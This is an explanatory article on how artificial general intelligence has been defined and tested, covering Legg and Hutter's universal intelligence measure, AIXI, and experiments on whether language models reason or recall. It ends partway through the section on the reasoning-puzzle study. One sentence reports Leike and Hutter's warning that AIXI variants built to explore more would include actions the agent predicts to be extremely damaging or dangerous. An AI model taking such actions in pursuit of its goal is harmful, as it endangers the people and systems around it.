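# The threshold between statistical inference and artificial general intelligence, and the attempts to define it

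## What is being separated, and by which criteria

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Researchers have never agreed which abilities count or how high the level has to be. The disagreement became practical when large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text, began to pass professional exams and write software. Some researchers hold that these systems have reached general intelligence or soon will, while others hold that they only continue patterns in their data, however good the result looks.

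### From a line on a chart to a language model

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about unseen cases from patterns in observed data. Suppose a school nurse measures 200 children between the ages of six and twelve and draws the straight line that best fits the results, which gives 115 centimetres at age six and 6 centimetres more for each further year. For a nine-year-old the nurse has never measured, the line predicts 115 + 3 × 6 = 133 centimetres, which will usually be close. Good performance on cases outside the data is called generalisation. For a thirty-year-old teacher, the same line predicts 115 + 24 × 6 = 259 centimetres, which is far too tall because adults lie outside the range of examples the line came from, its training distribution. Even within that range, the nurse would have little reason to trust the line at age twelve if only three of the 200 children were that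 old.

A language model is related to that line but far more complex. Developers cut a huge body of text into short pieces, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training program looks up the piece that did come next and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that piece. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 1.39 when *p* is 0.25, 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, and 0 when *p* is 1. The program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more text, trillions of pieces in all. Afterwards developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and, for what are called reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before answering.

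Critics understandably call this pattern matching, since the penalty doesn't depend on whether a prediction is true or how the model reached it. After "17 × 24 =", a high probability for "408" earns the same low penalty whether the model worked out the product or had seen it on a thousand web pages. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling language models "deeply flawed imitators", and the phrase "stochastic parrots" expresses a similar suspicion.

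The standard reply is that prediction is defined narrowly but takes broad abilities in practice. George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a version of this argument, holding that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. A model will continue a chemistry textbook better if it has learned some chemistry.

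Both camps can accept the same account of the training. The optimists bet that the structure of general intelligence is latent in the statistical regularities of large and diverse datasets, and that a big enough model will extract it. Boris Kriuk (2026) describes this bet in an independent monograph, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, although he doubts it. Calling the training "statistical" doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how much there is to find in human text and how much of it training recovers. Unlike the nurse, who can see that thirty is not between six and twelve, neither side can tell at a glance whether an exam question lies outside a training distribution of trillions of words.

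### A name for what machines can do

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about the arms races that new technologies might set off. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. They need not copy the brain's design or be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in those tasks. Complexity is an internal property of the machine, but his argument hardly depends on it, because a less complex program that ran factories and planned battles equally well would start the same arms race.

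Five years later, a group who did not know Gubrud's paper coined the term again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for alternatives by email, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Both names were in use for a while. Peter Voss's chapter for the book, *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), gave the book's title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

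The editors also had reasons to avoid "strong AI", a term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to Goertzel an unfair description of a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a contrast of breadth, and in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* they contrasted programs for chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem-proving, some of them extremely successful, with projects that aim at general intelligence. The word "general" also has a link to psychology, where IQ tests are supposed to measure the *g* factor.

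### Two questions in one phrase

"Statistical inference" describes how a system works internally, while "AGI" describes what it can do, so they are an odd pair of alternatives. The opposite of a general system is a narrow one, and either kind may or may not be statistical. The nurse's line is narrow and statistical, while a pocket calculator is narrow and uses no statistics. Several projects of the last century tried to reach general intelligence through hand-written rules. Had one of them succeeded, the result would have been general without being statistical. A system might likewise be entirely statistical and still be general.

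A general system also does not have to work as people do. Musser notes that language is a separate faculty in humans, since people who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas does not see such a clean separation between language and reasoning in language models. This difference in mechanism does not show how wide a range of tasks the models can handle.

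Mechanism still matters as evidence, and this is the critics' strongest argument. No test covers every task, so calling a system general is a prediction about tasks it has not yet been given. That prediction will fail on unfamiliar tasks if the system mostly retrieves stored answers, but it may succeed if the system has learned procedures that work beyond its examples. In this form, the pattern-matching charge is a claim about capability that experimenters can check. Some people also mean that a machine with the wrong internal mechanism would not be intelligent whatever it did, and Agüera y Arcas remarks that many who say "AGI" today are really asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Test scores can't settle either issue, and Gubrud had already set the question of consciousness aside in 1997.

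### The criteria

Even people who agree to judge by capability judge by different things. Five criteria recur, and most definitions combine several of them.

Breadth is the range of different tasks a system can do at a stated level. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, would call a system AGI only if it matched every cognitive ability of the human brain. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a looser version. It says the common definition requires human-level capability across "the vast majority" of cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify and still fall short on many others.

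Level of performance is separate from generality. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Performance must also be measured against someone, and the median office worker is a very different standard from the best living specialist. METR chooses expert level for its own purposes and includes complex projects that take months.

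A third criterion is transfer, the use of what a system learned on one kind of task to do or learn another, together with the efficiency of that learning. Voss treated this as central, defining general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", so existing skills count for little by themselves. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, criticizes today's models for falling short on this criterion. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better, a standard that no human meets.

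Autonomy is how far a system carries out a task without human direction or correction. Voss wanted autonomy in learning as well as in work. Kriuk argues that language models are less autonomous than they appear, because human involvement has shifted to choosing the prompts, the settings for further training and the documents a model consults.

Some definitions use economic value as the criterion. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to "economically valuable work", and METR also lists definitions based on 100 billion dollars of profit or 10 per cent growth of the world economy. These last two measure economic outcomes, which also depend on prices, regulation and how quickly firms adopt new tools, so the same software could count as AGI in one economy but not in another.

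A hypothetical language model, Clerk, shows how much depends on the choice of criteria. Law firms, hospitals and software companies rent it. It does 900 of 1,000 kinds of desk task as well as the median professional, and 40 of those better than any living specialist. It remembers nothing from one job to the next. Its developer needs 20,000 worked examples to teach it a firm's new filing code, while a new employee needs ten. It works for about three hours before someone has to correct it. It does a third of the work its customers pay for and earns its owner 20 billion dollars of profit a year.

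| Criterion | Threshold | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Most kinds of desk task | Passes |
| Breadth | Everything a human mind can do | Fails |
| Level | The median professional, on most tasks | Passes |
| Level | The best specialist, on most tasks | Fails |
| Learning efficiency | As few examples as a person needs | Fails |
| Autonomy | A month-long project without correction | Fails |
| Economic value | More than half of paid work | Fails |
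| Economic value | 100 billion dollars of total profit | Passes after five years |

The verdicts on Clerk conflict even though nobody disputes the facts about it. The last row is the strangest, because Clerk becomes an AGI in its fifth year without getting better at anything.

Kriuk's ratings of real models are similarly mixed: very high on coverage of tasks, middling on adapting to a new task without human retuning, and close to zero on changing their own structure to suit a problem. He bases these ratings on his own judgement rather than a test. Unlike the other two, the third property is a condition on mechanism rather than a capability, because a model could keep one fixed structure and still do everything a person can do.

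### Where to put the line

Suppose everyone agreed to judge generality by breadth, and counted a system with Clerk's 900 tasks as general. It is hard to believe that removing one obscure task would change that, or removing a second. But if we repeat the step often enough, a program that only sorts invoices is general too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because removing single grains from a heap of sand raises the same puzzle. A few of them think that a sharp boundary exists and that nobody can know where. Even if they are right, in practice there are clear cases at both ends and no visible line between them. Goertzel, who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", concedes that no real-world intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others.

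The threshold is harder to define when there are several criteria. If one system does more tasks and another learns faster, ranking them requires deciding how much each quality matters. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". There is also no reason to expect a machine's abilities to reach it at the same time. Gubrud had already expected AI to develop in forms only roughly like human intelligence, and to bypass human equivalence.

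A natural boundary might still exist, just as water has a boiling point even though temperature comes in degrees. Such a boundary would exist if progress in one ability set off a jump in many others. Agüera y Arcas believes that language did this. He calls it an "AGI-complete" task, one whose mastery opens the way to a broader capacity. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He may be right about the jump, but it would place the boundary years in the past, before systems that could barely write a paragraph. That would be of little use to an employer or a legislator who wants to know when to act.

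Definitions of AGI can use a conventional threshold. Electoral law sets a minimum voting age even though people mature gradually. American law lets people vote at 18 and buy alcohol at 21 without contradiction, because the two limits guard against different mistakes. A conventional threshold is good if it tracks what its users care about and outsiders can check it. A threshold for AGI therefore has to be chosen with its purpose in mind. A regulator who fears losing control of a system should look at autonomy, while a firm planning its staffing will care more about cost and reliability.

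An essay on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), concludes that AGI is a standard for people to agree on and that they have not yet done so. It also notes that all four definitions it compares come from people who are trying to build AGI. An operational definition, which states a test and the result that counts as passing, offers some protection against this conflict of interest, provided that its makers fix it in advance. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from a body of researchers in the field, lists tests that range from Turing's imitation game to making coffee, and finds none with general acceptance. One is a set of ten tasks from Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Seven or nine would have been as defensible, but the threshold is useful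 because they set it before any results were known.

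## Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to measure intelligence across all tasks, because a test of ten tasks would leave out nearly everything else a machine might have to do. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically. The resulting measure covers every task that a computer could set and makes no reference to people, language or paid work.

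### The formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent takes an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. Nobody tells the agent the rules in advance, so it has to learn in order to score well.

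The measure adds up the agent's results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer program can describe.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may pay more than 1 in total, so an endless coin game would have to offer ever smaller prizes.
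- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed "reference machine", a computer that can run any program.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation of the data. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers followed by 58.

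Suppose there were only two environments, a simple game with a complexity of 2 bits and a complex one with 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/1024. A specialist agent is excellent at the complex game, while a generalist is good at the simple one.

| Agent | Reward in the simple game | Reward in the complex game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2/4 + 0.9/1024 = 0.0509 |
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8/4 + 0.1/1024 = 0.2001 |

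The generalist scores almost four times as much, because a point of reward in the simple game is worth 256 points in the complex one. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, picks the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude program ranks higher because it can learn simple regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. They also wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

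### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The weights come from a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose the digits so far are 0101. A predictor using Solomonoff induction starts with every program the reference machine can run and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. It then discards every program whose output does not begin with 0101. Suppose only two programs survive: one of 5 bits that prints 01 repeatedly for ever, and one of 9 bits that prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the predictor gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent, to a 0 as the next digit. In the full method, infinitely many programs survive, and the predictor adds up all their weights. When the next digit arrives, it discards the programs that got it wrong and repeats the calculation.

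This is a very pure form of statistical inference, and in theory it works very well. If a deterministic program generates the digits, the predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence is. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the limit depends on the sequence's complexity.

Prediction does not yet choose an action. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, adds that part:

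1. It keeps a weighted list of all the environments that fit its history of actions, observations and rewards, with the shorter descriptions weighted more heavily.
2. For each action open to it, it works out what every environment on the list might do next, what it could best do after that, and so on into the future.
3. It averages the expected rewards over the environments, using the weights, and takes the action with the highest average.
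4. It receives a new observation and reward, revises the weights and starts again.

AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure because it maximises the sum that the measure computes. So the ideal general intelligence, on this account, combines statistical inference with planning. Scores range from that of an agent that acts at random up to AIXI's, and Legg and Hutter set no threshold in that range where general intelligence begins.

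The score also doesn't depend on how an agent earns its reward. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether a machine works this way, because a table that did well in a wide range of environments would be an immensely capable machine. Leike and Hutter prove that, in a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, a big enough table of AIXI's early moves would score almost as high as AIXI. No real machine has room for such a table, so a high score would still be good evidence that a machine had found a more efficient method, though the score is hard to obtain.

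### What the score depends on

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's measure, because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities, which mathematicians find useful even though they can check for only some regularities.

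A workable test would sample environments and use a substitute for K that takes running time into account. One such test, the C-Test, already existed in 2007. People or machines taking it continue letter sequences of measured complexity. An easy sequence is a, d, g, j, which continues with m, and a harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g. Legg and Hutter object that the C-Test only measures prediction, since nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) addressed the harder case of agents whose actions do affect what comes next. They call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish.

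The ranking also depends on the reference machine, and better approximation does not change that, because a program's length varies with the language it is written in. Any universal machine can imitate another by using a translating program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any K. For prediction this is nearly harmless, because it adds only a limited number of mistakes. In the formula for Υ, however, K is in the exponent, and a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. On a second machine that has a short built-in command for the complex game in the table above and needs 10 bits for the simple one, the two weights are swapped, so the specialist scores 0.225 and the generalist 0.026.

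Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that it can be large. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it, and they choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very high weight. AIXI then keeps to the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. It therefore never gets evidence about what would happen if it departed, unlike a predictor, which can correct bad starting weights because it sees its mistakes.

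An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Any policy that a computer can carry out also scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes doing nothing, and they call the score "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs were designed to produce the results, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a short translator to and from some ordinary machine still leaves the ordinary machine to be chosen, and it may not exclude the machines in the proofs. For example, a machine that makes AIXI follow a given policy whenever the expected reward is above 1/1000 can run the original machine's programs with about 10 bits added to each.

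Another objection to *Universal Intelligence* applies whichever machine one picks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number puzzles do seem a weak defence of the razor, because they show that examiners regard the simplest continuation as clever but leave open whether the situations an agent will meet follow simple rules.

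### Generality relative to a set of tasks

The weights in the formula reflect a decision about which tasks matter most. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that every claim of generality needs such a decision. In his view, anyone who calls a system an AGI must specify which tasks they mean, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much computing power, memory and time the system may use. Without those details, the claim is undefined rather than false.

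His definition of AGI includes a distribution of tasks from the outset, so it follows directly that his AGI depends on one. His better argument concerns definitions that leave the distribution out. If a general system must solve every problem anyone can state, no program qualifies, because some problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop, are provably beyond all programs. If the definition excludes such problems, what counts as general depends mostly on which problems remain.

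Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the tasks can destroy a system's generality. How worrying this is depends on which of his two measures of "small" is used. The first is the share of tasks replaced. Suppose the definition demands success on 95 per cent of tasks. Replacing one task in a hundred can push a system at 95.5 per cent below the line, but not a system at 99, so the fragility comes from the cut-off. The second measure is how far the tasks move, which allows every task to change slightly at once. A system that fails whenever someone rewords a question could then fail nearly every task, and that would be a real weakness in the system.

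He also argues that no computer procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. This is a serious obstacle for a machine meant to improve itself by certifying its successors. Testers can still estimate an agent's success rate, with a margin of error, by drawing tasks at random from a stated distribution.

### Are people general?

Majumdar argues that not even humans are general in any formal sense, because they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had already made the same point on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". He cited chess, saying that humans "suck" at it compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

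Demis Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk backed him. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he wrote that a general architecture can, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he considers human brains and large AI models to be approximately such architectures. As for chess, he thought it more remarkable that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game.

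LeCun and three co-authors answered them in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say they have not confused "universal" with "general", because humans are neither. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, they argue, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to a small fraction of possible problems, and people don't notice this limit because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

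Both arguments prove too much. An old home computer with unlimited extra memory could also compute anything computable, yet nobody would call it intelligent, because somebody would have to write the programs. As for the other argument, most of the possible problems that people can't handle have no structure to learn, so failing at them is hardly a defect. Machines play chess better than humans, but skill at one game is a separate matter from breadth. Legg and Hutter had used chess to make the opposite point, that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

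Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts the same. A similar result holds for prediction. Someone who sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and guesses the fourth will be right for exactly 8 of the 16 possible sequences, whatever rule they use. Guessing 0 after 000 is right for 0000 and wrong for 0001, and a guess after any other three digits is also right for one sequence and wrong for one.

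The tie depends on all 16 sequences being equally common. If regular sequences come up more often, a rule that continues patterns will win. Legg and Hutter had given this answer to an earlier critic, since their measure gives more weight to simple environments than to complex ones. The theorem therefore rules out a method that beats all others without assumptions about the problems it will be applied to, but it leaves open whether one system can do well at everything people care about, because those tasks are a tiny, highly structured part of all possible problems.

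Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem as a claim that finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This is a separate argument, because the theorem does not involve energy. It also assumes that the energy is spread evenly. The weights in Υ add up to no more than 1, so a finite set of environments carries 99 per cent of the total weight, and an agent could concentrate on those. That set may still be far too big for any machine that could be built, so they may still be right that a very high Υ is out of reach in practice.

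The budget argument is more persuasive when applied to real machines. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that task. They doubt that a machine that also had to fold laundry would do as well. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Which effect is larger in a given system has to be determined by experiment rather than by a theorem.

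Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. This requirement is remarkably broad for a proposal that recommends specialisation, and many systems that would count as AGI under other definitions would fail it. It also depends on which tasks count as useful, which they leave open. Majumdar says every definition of AGI requires this choice of tasks.

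### Intelligence with limited resources

AIXI has unlimited time to compute each action. In a 1995 work that Legg and Hutter quote, the AI researcher Pei Wang assumes the opposite, defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". On that view, AIXI is a poor ideal because it never faces the problem that intelligence exists to solve. A person with ten minutes to escape a burning building can't compare every possible route and has to decide what to ignore.

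Legg and Hutter consider the extra condition of limited resources either superfluous or wrong. It is superfluous if all real machines have limited resources anyway. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be wrong, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The rat is a good example against treating efficiency as the whole of intelligence, but Wang's definition doesn't require that. Elsewhere in the same paper, they remark that solving a problem by trying a vast number of solutions might not take much intelligence, yet AIXI works in much that way, except that it tries them in its calculations.

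The choice between the two definitions affects where researchers look for progress. By Legg and Hutter's measure, a system that needs a thousand times the computing power to reach the same results as another is just as intelligent, but by Wang's definition it is probably less so. Wang's definition is closer to the situation of real machines, which have limited computing power, although it has no formula for ranking systems.

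Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist who also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, describes AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that can plan and carry out useful experiments. A scientist can't test everything and has to judge which experiments are worth the resources they use. AIXI with a badly chosen reference machine fails at this, since it may never run the experiment that would correct it. Researchers have designed variants that explore more, but Leike and Hutter warn that the extra exploration includes actions the agent predicts will be extremely damaging or dangerous.

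## Experiments on whether language models reason or recall

Legg and Hutter did not mind if a machine earned its score by looking up answers in a table, because no real table could cover a wide range of environments. But a language model's training text may contain the questions it is later tested on, or thousands of similar ones. A high score is then weak evidence of how the model would perform on new tasks. Researchers have tried to distinguish reasoning from recall by altering familiar tasks and by examining what happens inside the models.

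### The parrot argument

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that the text looks coherent because readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with human writers.

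Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the idea in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually can imitate one islander well enough to make small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to send.

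The bear attack scenario leads to the testable prediction that performance should fall when familiar patterns stop helping, and fall almost to nothing if the system only retrieves stored answers.

Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, did much better on coding problems published before its training data ended than on later ones. She also reworded an exam question on which a professor had given ChatGPT an A+, and ChatGPT's new answer was incoherent. Some systems had learned real but irrelevant regularities. One classifier of skin tumours relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because pictures of malignant tumours more often did. Mitchell recommended a method from child psychology: giving many variations of each question and checking whether the system still answers correctly.

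In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) attribute high scores to contamination, the overlap between training data and test data. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. The audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which is good evidence of recall. It also found that some of the tests rejected correct repairs, which would make scores too low. As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, contamination does not explain every high score, although testers can rarely rule it out.

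### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that models could already do and changed a rule in each. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base nine, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. Anyone who understands carrying can add in both base nine and ordinary base ten. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, which is written 10.

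GPT-4 got all of 1,000 sums right in base ten, but only 23.4 per cent in base nine. To check whether it had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the next number after a given one in base nine, and 90 per cent of those answers were right. Misreading the instruction therefore can't explain most of the failures. Asking the model to think step by step helped somewhat, and the table gives GPT-4's results with that prompt.

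| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base ten or base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program returns, with lists numbered from 0 or from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with the normal set-up or with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Judging arguments whose premises fit common sense or contradict it | 98.8% | 82.7% |

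The chess result is close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The base-nine result is far above guessing, and rose to 88.4 per cent when the prompt included 16 worked examples. GPT-4 was therefore doing more than repeating stored sums, but much less than applying a general method. Wu and colleagues conclude that one system can both reason and recite.

Comparing the bases gives a clearer sign of recall. Bases nine and eleven are closest to ten, but bases eight and sixteen appear more often in text because programmers use them. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 82.3 per cent in base eight and 63 per cent in base sixteen, against 38.4 per cent in base eleven. Base sixteen needs six extra digits, so its higher score than base eleven is hard to explain except by its familiarity.

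Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suppose that people might also do worse under an unfamiliar rule if they were short of time, and could succeed with enough time to check their work. This is plausible for base nine. But human reasoning also depends on familiar content. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that both people and language models judge an argument more accurately when its conclusion is believable. A drop on altered tasks shows that a system depends on familiar material, and the size of the drop matters more than whether one occurs.

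### School arithmetic with an irrelevant detail

A milder alteration keeps the rules and changes only the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. They then generated 50 versions of each problem with new names and numbers.

Some small models did noticeably worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87 to 79.1 per cent, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88 to 82.1. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95 to 94.9 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, because 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than they typically did on the new versions.

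This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easy, most models would score lower on the new versions. The new versions also have somewhat more three-digit answers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the two models they checked could add numbers of that size almost without error. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors also objected to the statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drop is not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

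Their other experiment, which added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer, had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent, and that of o1-preview, the best model in the test, from 92.7 to 77.4. Several models did not improve when given eight solved versions of the same problem, though some weaker ones improved considerably.

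Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that the models turn phrases into operations without understanding them. The errors fit that description. For example, the models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. The researchers also say they would not expect such variability from a schoolchild with real mathematical understanding, but they tested no schoolchildren. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils combined the numbers and gave an age, since school problems teach people as well as models to use every number they are given.

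### Apple's puzzles

By 2025 several companies offered reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked whether the long intermediate working of these models amounted to a general ability to solve problems. The team, at Apple, did not trust the usual maths tests. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition, than on the 2024 edition, but the models scored lower, which suggested that some of the older problems were in their training data. The team used four puzzles instead, each of which becomes bigger with every piece added:

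- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of *n* disks has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time and never with a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue counters in a row change sides by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over one counter of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
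- In Blocks World, *n* blocks in stacks have to reach a given new arrangement, and the number of moves grows roughly in line with *n*.

Each model made 25 attempts at each size. A program checked every move, and one wrong move made the attempt a failure. Each attempt could use up to 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The experiment mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3.

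On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote far less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, though it takes only 11 moves.

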